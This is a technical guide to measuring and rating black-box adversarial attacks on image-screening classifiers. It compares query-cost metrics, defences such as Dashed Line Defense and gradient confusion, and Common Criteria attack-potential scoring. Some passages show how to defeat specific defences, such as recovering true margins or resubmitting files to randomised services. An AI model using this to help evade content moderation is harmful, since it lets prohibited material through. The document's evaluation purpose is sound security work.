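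Whether the mean query count includes failed attacks can reverse a ranking. Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE and IMPACT under the same conditions with a limit of 10,000 queries. A reader can recover the mean for successful attacks alone by subtracting the failures' contribution from the reported mean and dividing by the success rate.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean, failures charged 10,000 | Mean, successes only (calculated) |
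|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 646 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 437 |

STROKE uses slightly fewer queries by the first average, and IMPACT uses far fewer by the second. Both averages are correct, because IMPACT needed fewer queries on the images where it succeeded but failed on more images than STROKE did.

The same calculation helps with defended models. Against a classifier protected by PatchGuard, a defence against patches, STROKE averaged 4,817 queries, about six times the figure for the ordinary ResNet-50. But it succeeded on only 55.2% of images, and the queries counted for failed attacks account for 4,480 of the 4,817. The successful attacks needed about 610 queries each, about as many as on the undefended model. The two classifiers differ in more than the defence, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the defence stopped many attacks without making the rest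 need more queries. From the average alone, a reader would have concluded that every attack needed more.

### When flagged queries cost more

All of these measures treat one query as equal to any other. On a service that screens for prohibited content, that is rarely true. An upload that the service permits costs the user almost nothing, while a flagged one may lead to a warning, a slower connection or a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose this measure:

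cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the target model labels as bad, c_0 is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Whether a query is flagged depends only on the classifier's label, so a photograph of a puppy counts if the classifier mistakes it for prohibited content, while a successful adversarial example does not.

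Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds for several label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has no prohibited class, so they treated each photograph's own class as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median distance of 10 in l2 or 8/255 in l-infinity.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
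| l2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| l2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| l2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| l-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| l-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. The percentage alone is a poor guide, because under the l-infinity limit RayS had a higher percentage of its queries flagged than HopSkipJump but only about a seventh as many flagged queries. Within each norm, the attacks that made fewer queries also made fewer flagged ones, so ranking them by flagged queries instead of total queries wouldn't change their order.

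Score-based attacks have low query totals but do less well on this measure. An untargeted attack that starts from the original photograph gets the original label until it succeeds, so every query except the last is flagged. Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50, at the wider limit of 0.05, would include about 72 flagged queries.

The order can change when an attack is designed to make fewer flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues modified existing attacks in this way and tested them on ImageNet, on distinguishing dogs from everything else, and on a detector of sexual content. Flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, they fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Against a commercial detector, the original RayS made 2.2 times as many flagged queries as the modified version.

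For l2 attacks, the trade-off was far less favourable. The modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. With the l2 figures in the table, cutting flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 would save about 318 of them, while a 350-fold increase in unflagged queries would add about 279,000. This would lower the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query cost almost 900 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues put the required ratio at roughly 1,000. Since the real ratio varies between services and is hard to estimate, they recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own costs.

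Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this earlier work in effect treated unflagged queries as free. They write the total as

total cost = N_flagged × c* + N_unflagged

where c* says how many unflagged queries cost as much as one flagged query. In the notation of the earlier formula, c* is (c_0 + c_flagged)/c_0. Ordinary comparisons of attacks set c* to 1, and the attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues correspond to an infinite c*.

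Their example is the social network X, for which they give a limit of 2,400 posts a day and a suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. If suspension takes ten violations, an attacker with half their queries flagged would lose an account after about 20 posts. An attacker who made a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones would lose ten accounts to violations, and would also reach the daily limit more than 400 times. If the attacker opened a new account each time, the "free" unflagged queries would use up far more accounts than the flagged ones.

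These figures imply a c* of 240, well below the 1,000 that would make the modified l2 attack worthwhile. But the calculation assumes an impatient attacker. One willing to wait could send the million posts from a single account over about 14 months.

Salmani and colleagues adapt existing attacks to minimise this total for any value of c*. They report lower total costs and smaller changes to the image than earlier methods, with improvements of "up to 40%" in some settings. That figure is a best case, and the summary doesn't separate savings in cost from reductions in the size of the change, so it doesn't justify simply taking 40% off a measured cost to allow for a better attacker. For the narrower task of finding the decision boundary along a line, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their replacement when c* was 1,000.

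### Queries spent once for many images

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target model's answers pays most of the cost before attacking any particular image. If the preparation takes P queries, the attacker then attacks n images, and each of those takes q more, the cost per image is

q + P/n

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, measured how success depends on P. They trained a surrogate on synthetic pictures from an online image generator, then submitted some of the pictures to the target model, once each, and used its answers to refine the surrogate. They ran a white-box attack on the surrogate and tested the resulting adversarial images on the target. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of untargeted attacks rose from 68.79% with 10,000 preparation queries to 99.32% with 200,000.

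Whether 200,000 queries is a lot depends on how many images share them.

| Images attacked | Preparation queries per image, P = 10,000 | Preparation queries per image, P = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20 |

Submitting the final version of each image also takes one query. For 10,000 images, the smaller budget comes to 20,000 queries for about 6,879 successes, or 2.9 per success, and the larger one to 210,000 queries for about 9,932 successes, or 21 per success. The extra 190,000 queries produced about 3,053 more successes at 62 queries each, which is still few compared with most attacks that treat every image separately. If the operator replaces the model, though, the attacker may have to repeat the preparation.

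These success rates may not apply to a system that returns only labels. Shi and colleagues do not say what the target model returned when they varied the budget. In separate tests with 150,000 queries, the same attack succeeded on 70.79% of images when the target returned labels and 98.68% when it returned scores. The 99.32% is much closer to the result with scores, so a label-only attacker might get far less from a large budget.

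Their abstract can also be misread because one sentence gives both the 98.68% success rate and a claim to use one hundredth of the query budget of earlier methods. The hundredfold saving comes from experiments on copying a model. In the attack experiments, every method had the same budget of 150,000 queries.

The query count also leaves out image generation and computing time. Shi and colleagues generated 200,000 synthetic pictures for each data set, and the attack with 150,000 queries took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. If the attacker has to pay for each generated picture, the pictures may cost more than the target model's answers.

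### The price of a successful image

For a service that charges for each image, the tester can convert queries into money:

price per success = (price per query × all queries, including failures + other costs) / successes

At an illustrative price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, attack A in the five-image example costs $30.90 for three successes, or $10.30 each, and attack B costs $21.90 for four, or about $5.48 each. With a limit of 500 queries, either attack would cost $0.80 per success. A tester should replace the illustrative price with the provider's price on the day of the test, and record the date and any free allowance.

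Against Google's image-labelling service, the per-image version of DPAttack succeeded on every test image at a limit of 0.05, with an average of 19 queries, or just under 3 cents per image at the assumed price. ADBA succeeded on 53% and averaged 28 queries on its successes, or about 4 cents each. The attacker also pays for queries on failures, so an average over successes gives the full price only if every attack succeeds. If the attacker gave up on each failure after 100 queries, ADBA's price per success would be about 18 cents, and after 1,000 queries it would be $1.37.

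These sums are small for an attacker with one photograph, but they add up in an evaluation. On the commercial services, Liu and colleagues compared their attack only with ADBA because of the cost of the calls.

### Running time

Two attacks with similar query counts can differ greatly in computing time. Gupta and colleagues timed three score-based attacks on a ResNet-50, using the same images, hardware and batching, and a limit of 10,000 queries.

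| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, failures charged 10,000 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |

IMPACT needed only 5% more queries than STROKE but took about 100 times as long, because it does much more work to choose each query. This difference in running time determines which attack is practical for a laboratory that attacks thousands of images on a local copy.

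It matters less to someone attacking a live service. The experiment processed many images together on a fast graphics processor, so 0.22 seconds is each image's share of the total time, not how long an attacker with one photograph would wait. If a remote service answered each query in a tenth of a second and the attacker sent one at a time, 796 queries would take 80 seconds and 839 would take 84, not counting local computation. On a service that accepts 200 uploads a day, either attack would take about four days.

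Transfer attacks may send the target model only the final image, so nearly all the attacker's effort is local computation. Researchers usually compare these attacks by giving each the same number of rounds on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues did this for targeted transfer attacks, then compared them again by giving each 30 minutes per batch of images. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM at equal rounds. But MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast, so it completed about twice as many rounds and did better when time was equal. Its lead over Admix-FGSM was small at equal rounds and much larger at equal time.

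An attacker with a deadline would therefore choose the wrong attack from a table that compares attacks by rounds. Suya and colleagues found that the success rates of query-based attacks can also change when the attacks are compared by local running time instead of queries, and they recommend reporting both for those attacks. Running times depend on the equipment, so a tester has to state the processor and batch size, and should run competing attacks on the same machine instead of copying times from different papers.

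## Testing a system that defends itself against queries

Without retraining its classifier, a service can make an attack take more effort by changing what users may send or how much each answer reveals. The classifier itself may be as easy to fool as before.

| Defence | What it changes | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | The answer contains only a label | The label |
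| Rounding scores | Small differences disappear | The label and large differences |
| Adding noise | The image, the network's internal values or the scores vary from call to call | The average over many calls |
| Reshaping scores | A rule replaces the true scores with misleading ones | The label, and the true scores if the attacker can undo the rule |
| Comparing queries | The service blocks or reports images similar to earlier ones | Any image unlike the earlier ones |
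| Limiting accounts or rates | Each user gets fewer answers per day | Every answer within the limit |

A rate limit does little if the attack needs fewer queries than the limit allows. DPAttack uses a median of 39 queries on ResNet-50, so an account allowed 200 uploads each day could attack about five typical photographs.

### Adding noise

An attacker who compares two noisy scores can't tell whether a small drop came from altering the image or from the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random positive factor on each call. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the label doesn't change. If "flagged" leads "permitted" by 2 in logits, its probability is 0.88. A factor of 0.5 lowers that to 0.73, and a factor of 10 raises it to almost 1.

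Square Attack succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. Its success rate fell to 60% when the factor ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43% when it ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. Adding noise to the image instead reduced the rate to 79% or 90%, depending on the amount of noise.

The usual response to noise is to submit each image several times and average the answers. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this with 1,000 rounds of Square Attack and ten queries per round. The attack succeeded 55% of the time against the narrower range of factors and 43% against the wider one. The standard attack had done at least as well with the same 10,000 queries, so averaging was no better than running more rounds, although the two experiments used different samples of images.

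Averaging also doesn't exploit how this defence works. The defence multiplies every logit in an answer by one factor, so the ratios between logit differences don't change. An attacker who sees the scores of three or more classes could search on those ratios without averaging, and the paper's adaptive tests don't cover this attack.

### Dashed Line Defense

A reshaping defence replaces the true margin with a misleading one. AAA, a defence from 2022, makes the reported margin rise over some stretches where the true margin falls. The attacker can respond by switching between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stops. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that this switching raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%, while the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

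Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, to withstand this switching. It divides the range of true margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length τ. If b is the bottom of an interval and r is the true margin's distance above it, the reported margin lies on one of two lines:

- upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower line: b + hτ − hr

The reported margin increases with the true margin on the upper line and decreases on the lower one. Each interval consists of narrow bands that alternate between the two lines. The defence then adjusts the top class's score to produce the reported margin, without changing the label.

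With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a search could go like this.

| True margin | Line | Reported margin | Square Attack's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 | Starts here |
| 4.5 | Lower | 0.45 | Keeps the change |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 | Discards an improvement |
| 2.0 | Upper | 3.20 | Discards an improvement |
| 5.5 | Lower | 0.15 | Keeps a change for the worse |

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each model classified correctly before the attack. They used only Square Attack, with 2,500 queries at an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 1,500 at an l2 limit of 10. They tried the standard version and three variants, which involved switching direction, keeping half of the worse candidates at random, and simulated annealing, which keeps worse candidates often at first and rarely later. Under the l-infinity limit, annealing reduced the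 defended models' accuracy the most.

| Model | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, defended | Annealing, no defence | Annealing, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

Fu and colleagues treat the annealing results as the defence's worst case, but annealing is a poor attack. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack left it with 1.6%. The defended model's 60.9% accuracy under annealing may therefore be due more to annealing's weakness than to the defence.

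An attacker who knows τ and h can also mount a much stronger attack by recovering the true margins and running the standard attack on them, unless the service rounds its scores heavily. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which line a reported margin came from, but in the lowest interval, the lower line never goes above 1.8 and the upper line never goes below it. A reported margin of 0.45 must therefore come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.45)/0.3 = 4.5. The same calculation works in every interval. None of the four tested versions recovers the true margins.

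### Gradient confusion

The defence that Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the classifier's gradients to choose misleading scores for each query.

1. Calculate how every logit responds to every value in the image.
2. Work out how the reported margin would have to depend on the logits for its gradient to point away from the true one.
3. Search for probabilities that come close to this, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5. For ImageNet, adjust only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.
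4. Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and restore the original top label if it has changed.

Javeri and colleagues ran four score-based attacks with 1,000 queries per image. The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives some of the attack success rates, including those for BruSLe, an attack that changes only a few pixels.

| Model and data | Attack | No defence | Defended |
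|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, l-infinity | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | BruSLe, l0 | 79.8% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack, l-infinity | 97.9% | 33.8% |

On ViT-B/16, the older AAA limited the same Square Attack to 26.7%, so gradient confusion is not always the stronger defence against a standard attack.

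The defense only partly misdirects the attacker. An angle of 180° between the true and reported gradients would send the attacker exactly the wrong way, but for ten ImageNet photographs the average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and many were near 50°. At 50°, a very small random change has a 50/180 chance, or about 28%, of moving the true and reported margins in opposite directions, so the attacker would still correctly keep or discard it about 72% of the time.

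One of the paper's theorems is also weaker than it looks. It shows that the defence raises an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating attacker remains from the goal after a given number of queries, but a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the attack gets slower. Fu and colleagues raise much the same objection to the theory behind an earlier noise defence.

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images and switching direction on 30.1%. They treat 30.1% as the worst case, but the standard attack succeeded on 33.8% under the l-infinity limit. They don't state the norm for the adaptive attacks. Averaging had little chance of working because the defence always returns the same answer to the same image. Repeating each query ten times therefore leaves only 100 useful queries out of 1,000.

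### What an adaptive test has to include

Neither paper reports a label-only, transfer or targeted attack. The missing label-only and transfer attacks matter most because both defences preserve the label. A label-only attacker gets the same answers whether the defence is on or off, and Fu and colleagues say that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in that case. DPAttack succeeded 97.5% of the time within 1,000 queries against ResNet-50, one of the models that Javeri and colleagues defend. Their ResNet-50 may have different trained weights, but nothing in their defence would make that attack harder.

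An adaptive test starts from the assumption that the attacker knows the defence and its settings, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle. The tester should then:

- run the standard attack with the defence on and off, using the same images;
- change the attack to suit the defence, and check that the changed version still works when the defence is off;
- add label-only attacks if the defence alters only the scores, and transfer attacks if the claim allows surrogate models;
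- include the standard attack when reporting the worst case.

Suppose the screening service returned reshaped scores, and a laboratory attacked 500 correctly flagged photographs with 1,000 queries per attack.

| Attack | Successes, defence off | Successes, defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score-based | 240 | 40 |
| Adapted score-based | 235 | 150 |
| Label-only | 190 | 190 |
| Transfer | 60 | 60 |

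The maker could advertise a success rate of 8% (40 photographs), but an attacker who ignores the scores succeeds on 38% (190 photographs). The laboratory should report both columns, because the classifier might later run without the defence, or someone might find a way around it. An outside tester who can't switch the defence off still gets the label-only and transfer results for the bare model, since these are the same in both columns.

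### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A query-only attack usually submits hundreds of nearly identical images. A service can detect this by storing recent queries, condensing each into a short list of numbers, and flagging any new image that is too close to a stored one. Researchers call such defences "stateful" because they depend on what the service has already received.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a simple way to detect attacks by their similar queries and combined it with an existing defence against transfer attacks. Detection needs the second defence because a transfer attacker may submit only the finished image, so there are no similar queries to detect. The paper claims only that the combination "might offer black-box robustness".

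A later conference paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), reached a less encouraging conclusion about this kind of defence against black-box attacks. A tester therefore shouldn't accept a detection rate measured only on standard attacks, which weren't designed to avoid detection.

Tuning also has limits. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on detection rates for a general class of these systems and relates them to false alarms. A looser similarity threshold detects more attacks but also flags people who upload a burst of nearly identical photographs or crop a refused picture and try again. Hooda and colleagues note that designers usually choose the threshold by hand.

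The tester should report the share of photographs on which the attack succeeded before the service blocked it, the number of queries before the first alarm, and the false alarm rate on real uploads. The security target has to specify what happens after an alarm. If the service only logs the alarm, the attacker can keep sending queries, and the alarm doesn't lower the success rate.

### When the same file gets different answers

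Suppose a randomised service gives the wrong answer to an altered photograph in 30% of calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that it answers correctly ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%. An attacker who submits the photograph ten times therefore has about a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

An attacker can resubmit the same file to a randomized defense until it gives a wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If p is the probability of a correct answer on one call, the probability of N correct answers in a row is p^N. A deterministic service is either always right or always wrong about a file, so resubmitting it gains the attacker nothing.

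An average over single calls does not show this difference. Suppose two services are each right on 90% of calls about 100 altered photographs. One is always wrong on ten of the photographs and always right on the rest. The other has a 10% chance of error on every call. If a tester submits each photograph ten times, the first service will be right every time on 90 photographs, and the second on only about 35.

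Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise for every call. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell below that of the fixed-noise version for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 in the original method. The attacker only had to resubmit the same image, without improving it or seeing any scores.

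They conclude that defences should avoid randomness when possible, but removing it weakened a defence in one of their own experiments. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it, kept 88% accuracy under a white-box attack with fresh noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating among three patterns restored accuracy to 88%. Rotation also limits a persistent attacker to three different answers per file.

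Whether one error is a breach depends on what the system does with its answer. One wrong answer is enough for the website, which publishes a photograph as soon as the service returns "permitted", and for a gate that opens after one match. A camera system that labels many frames and acts on the most common label can tolerate some errors. If each frame independently has a 30% chance of being mislabelled, the chance that most of 11 frames are wrong is about 8%. Successive frames often share the same errors, though, so the tester should measure directly how often the majority decision is wrong.

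Under the completed screening claim, a file counts as a success only if the service returns "permitted" again when the tester resubmits it. That works for a deterministic service. If a randomised service permits each file in 30% of calls, this check would reject 70% of the files that had already got through. For such a service, the claim should count the first "permitted" as a success and state how many times an attacker may submit each file.

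The tester also needs to submit the unaltered photograph as often as the altered one. If the service wrongly permits the original in 2% of calls, 100 submissions have an 87% chance of producing at least one error. The photograph then gets published, which is a real failure of the service but not one caused by the alteration.

### What honest users lose

Noise can make a classifier mislabel images it would otherwise get right. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that two levels of image noise reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues tested the same noise levels on images that a WideResNet-50 had first classified correctly, and the model then misclassified 2.6% and 4.2% of them. Their figures are probably higher partly because their sample started with no errors for the noise to correct.

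Defences that preserve the label can still make the confidence scores misleading. In a two-class service, a photograph with a true logit margin of 4.5 should get 99% confidence, but Dashed Line Defense would report the margin as 0.45, which gives 61%. A photograph with a true margin of 4.9 would still get 99%. A moderator who reviews everything below 90% would receive the first photograph but not the second, although the classifier is almost equally sure of both.

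Random scaling mostly exaggerates confidence, because about 95% of factors drawn evenly from 0.5 to 10 are above 1. On CIFAR-10, it raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 2.7% to 4.0%. AAA reduced it to 2.2%, because its design also corrects the confidence scores.

Gradient confusion changed the probabilities on ImageNet by a total of 0.58 on average, more than its stated limit of 0.5. A change of 0.58 means that 0.29 of probability moved from some classes to others. Gradient confusion also added about 15% to the time per answer.

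The main drawback of a defence that compares queries is false alarms. If a service receives a million honest uploads a day and 0.1% of them trigger an alarm, it wrongly stops 1,000 uploads. If it also catches ten attackers that day, with one alarm each, 99% of its alarms are false.

### False assurance or a higher price

Critics of these defences argue that they protect against earlier attacks without fixing the underlying fault. AAA's history supports this argument. Its designers added the wave-shaped version after a reviewer found a way around the first one, and attackers can now get around the wave-shaped version too. Berghoff and colleagues warned in 2020 that adaptive attackers might circumvent any single published defence, and concluded that developers have to combine measures at several levels.

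The argument for the defences is that security often means making an attack take more effort than it is worth. Switching direction beat AAA on most images but took about 26 times as many queries per success as the standard attack had. *Random Logit Scaling* accepts that enough repeated queries could cancel the defence's randomness, but argues that this would take more effort and make the attack easier to detect.

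A defence can legitimately aim to increase the number of queries an attack needs, provided that the tester measures it against the attack that succeeds with the fewest. *Random Logit Scaling* says that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. DPAttack's average of 180 queries on ResNet-50 shows that this no longer holds for untargeted attacks. A defence that preserves the label can't raise the average above 180 on that model, because the attacker can ignore the scores and use DPAttack.

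Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attack needs as much as reshaping them does, and it distorts nothing. Reshaping is therefore useful mainly when customers need scores, but the distortion harms those same customers. A maker who reshapes scores should claim that a successful attack takes more queries, as measured with the best label-only attack, not that the classifier is more robust.

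## Turning the measurements into a verdict

A success rate of 9% and an average of 600 queries measure what an attack did. To reach a verdict, a Common Criteria evaluator also has to rate how capable an attacker must be to carry out the attack. For a query-only attack, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when a measured success rate refutes the claim.

### How Common Criteria judges an attack

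Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this step vulnerability analysis. The evaluator lists the ways an attacker might break the product's functional requirements, rates the effort each would take, and runs tests where the analysis needs confirming. The evaluator then separates the attacks that broke a requirement from those shown to fail. The product fails if even one successful attack needs no more effort than the security target says the product can resist.

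The security target sets that level by naming one of five components, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Component | Attacker the product must resist | Where the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | Basic | Public sources such as security bulletins |
| VAN.2 | Basic | The same sources, plus an unstructured analysis based on experience of similar products |
| VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Research literature as well, plus parts of the design that raised concern |
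| VAN.4 | Moderate | Research literature, plus a planned analysis of all the design evidence |
| VAN.5 | High | The same as for VAN.4 |

The last column matters for query-only attacks because most of them first appear in research papers. Common Criteria doesn't expect an evaluator at VAN.1 or VAN.2 to know specific conference papers or university theses. A laboratory could therefore follow the rules at VAN.2 and never try the strongest known label-only attack. An author who wants such attacks covered should choose at least VAN.3, or list the attacks the laboratory must run.

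### The five factors

Attack potential is the total of the points for five factors.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month from two to six; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
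| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, which means that nobody can carry out the attack |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert can also devise new techniques. The maker shares restricted knowledge under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive knowledge within particular teams, and limits critical knowledge to a few individuals.

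The window of opportunity measures how much access the attack needs. It is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate if less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult if at least a month or at least a hundred samples. It is "none" if the attack takes so long that its goal is no longer worthwhile. For instance, a photograph that matters only on the day of an election is safe from an attack that takes five days.

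The total gives the attack's level. A successful attack then shows which components the product can still meet.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Components the product still meets | Components it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None | VAN.1 to VAN.5 |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 | VAN.3 to VAN.5 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 | VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 20 to 24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 | VAN.5 |
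| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.1 to VAN.5 | None |

According to the methodology, these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. An evaluator can choose a value between two levels and should ask the evaluation authority for guidance. No adjusted table for image classifiers appears to be in use yet. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) lists ISO/IEC 25959, a project on applying attack potential to deep learning.

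Both tables come from the 2022 methodology. ISO published a newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026, so a laboratory should check which edition its scheme requires and whether the points are the same in both.

### Rating two attacks on the screening service

Suppose an attacker spends four days tuning a published label-only attack on public models and five days submitting 1,000 versions of one photograph from one account. A second attacker has obtained the classifier's weights. This attacker spends ten days adapting a white-box attack to the way the service shrinks and recompresses images, and uploads only the finished file. The ratings below are illustrative.

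| Factor | Query-only attack | Points | White-box attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nine days | 2 | Ten days, once the attacker has the weights | 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient: can run and tune published software | 3 | Expert: can build stand-ins for steps without a gradient | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Critical: a few employees can reach the weights | 11 |
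| Window of opportunity | Moderate: five days of access | 4 | Easy: one upload | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: one graphics processor | 0 | Standard: one graphics processor | 0 |
| Total | Basic | 9 | High | 20 |

If the query-only attack breaks the requirement, the service fails every component. If only the white-box attack breaks it, the service still meets VAN.1 to VAN.4. At those levels, the evaluator would record the white-box attack as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit in the product's environment.

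The white-box total depends almost entirely on how well the maker guards the weights. If whole teams can open the file, the knowledge rating falls from 11 to 7 and the total to 16, which is Moderate. If the classifier is an unmodified public model, the total is 9, the same as for the query-only attack. The evaluator should also rate what the attacker needs, which may be less than what the tester used. A tester may use the weights to find an adversarial example quickly, but if a query-only attack would reach the same result, the attack with the lower total sets the rating.

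The query-only total of 9 is close to a boundary. If the evaluator decided that adapting the attack took an expert, the total would rise to 12, and a service that had failed every component would meet VAN.1 and VAN.2. Free software supports the lower rating, since Common Criteria notes that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack. The evaluator should record the reason for each rating so that the maker or another laboratory can challenge it.

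An author can also use the points to check whether the query budget suits the component. An attacker who needed 25 days of uploads after the four days of preparation would score 4 for elapsed time, 3 for expertise and 4 for the window. The total of 11 makes this an Enhanced-Basic attacker, whom a VAN.3 product should resist. At 200 uploads a day, the attacker could submit 5,000 versions of one photograph. The screening requirement covers only 1,000, so an attack that succeeded on the 3,000th version would not violate the requirement. An author who chooses VAN.3 should therefore raise the budget or explain why the service would stop the attacker sooner.

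### Keeping the smartcard tables apart

An evaluator looking for attack-potential tables will soon find the one for smartcards, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It scores an attack in two phases and adds the points. The identification phase covers creating the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation phase covers repeating it on another device, perhaps by a different attacker with a script. The general method instead gives one score for both phases.

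The smartcard document also has its own scale for elapsed time. On that scale, the query-only attack's four days of preparation would score 2 points and its five days of uploading would score 4, for a total of 6. The general table gives 2 points for all nine days. Mixing the two scales in one total would make an attack look harder than it is under either method. The smartcard document was not yet legally binding when ENISA released it, and it applies only to smartcards and similar devices.

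The idea behind the two phases is still useful for query-only attacks. The first attacker may need days to find settings that work against a service, but once that attacker publishes them, the next may only need to run a script. The evaluator can describe both cases in the report and still use the general table for the rating.

### When an attack works on only some photographs

Under the methodology, an attack either succeeds or fails, but a query-only attack may succeed on 9% of photographs and fail on the rest. The simplest way to handle this is to put the success-rate threshold in the functional requirement, as the screening service's maker does. An attack then breaks the requirement only if its success rate is above 10%, and the evaluator rates only attacks that break it.

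Without a threshold, a single altered photograph that gets through would break a requirement that the service always answers "flagged". Setting a threshold means the maker openly accepts that some attacks will succeed. Whether 10% is tolerable depends on how much harm each successful attack does, which attack potential doesn't measure.

An evaluator can also convert the success rate into effort. In the methodology's example, an attacker guesses a pass number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal accepts about one guess a minute without locking, so trying half the numbers, the average needed, takes 2,513 guesses and about 42 hours. In the example, the attack scores 1 point and is rated below Basic. Under the methodology's own tables, the total should be at least 2 and any total from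 0 to 9 is Basic, but the product fails either way.

The same conversion works for an attacker who has many interchangeable photographs and wants any one of them published. At a success rate of 9%, the attacker needs an average of about 11 photographs for one success, which takes up to about 11,100 queries. One account would need 56 days to send them. With four days of preparation, the attack scores 7 for elapsed time, 3 for expertise and 10 for a difficult window of opportunity. The total is 20, which is High.

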